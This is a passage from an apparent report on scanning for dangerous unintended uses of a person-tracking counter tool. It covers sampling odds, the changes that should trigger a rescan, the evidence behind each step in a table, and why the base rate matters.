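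The company's chance of finding customers who track people depends heavily on how many it checks. If 1% of shops were tracking people, checking 100 randomly chosen shops would give a 63% chance of finding at least one that was, and checking 300 would give a 95% chance. Both figures assume that a check would reveal the tracking, which some shops would have good reason to hide.

Some changes should prompt a fresh scan even if the tool itself stays the same:

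- **Access.** If the company publishes its code, outsiders can retrain the tool to recognise people, and the company can no longer see what they do with it.
- **Price.** A private individual may be able to afford a tool that once only large shops could buy. Cheap magnetrons did something similar for the home microwave oven.
- **Connected tools.** A shop that links the counter to its tills can match a person's position to a card payment, which attaches a name to what was previously an anonymous track.

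The case histories suggest these triggers, but nobody has tested whether scans prompted by them catch more dangerous uses than scans at fixed intervals. The other steps have somewhat better support, although each still leaves something to judgement:

| Step | Main support | What rests on judgement alone |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the tool without its purpose | Training of this kind helped people solve puzzles | How finely to divide the tool |
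| Search from the tool and from the harms | IKEA customers found exaptive uses both ways | Which harms to start from |
| Estimate the missing uses | Tests on software and official registers | Which uses count as the same |
| Flag dangerous uses | Accuracy of one health scan | What counts as dangerous, and the base rate |
| Test flagged uses | The overhead-camera competition | What score is worrying |
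| Watch customers | Clinicians found most new uses in a drug survey | What to record |
| Scan again after a change | Case histories only | How large a change should prompt a scan |

The base rate matters most of these judgements. Raising it from 1% to 5% makes a flag almost five times as reliable, and both figures are guesses. A regulator could start to replace them with data by keeping every list, flag and test result, including those for uses that turned out to be harmless.
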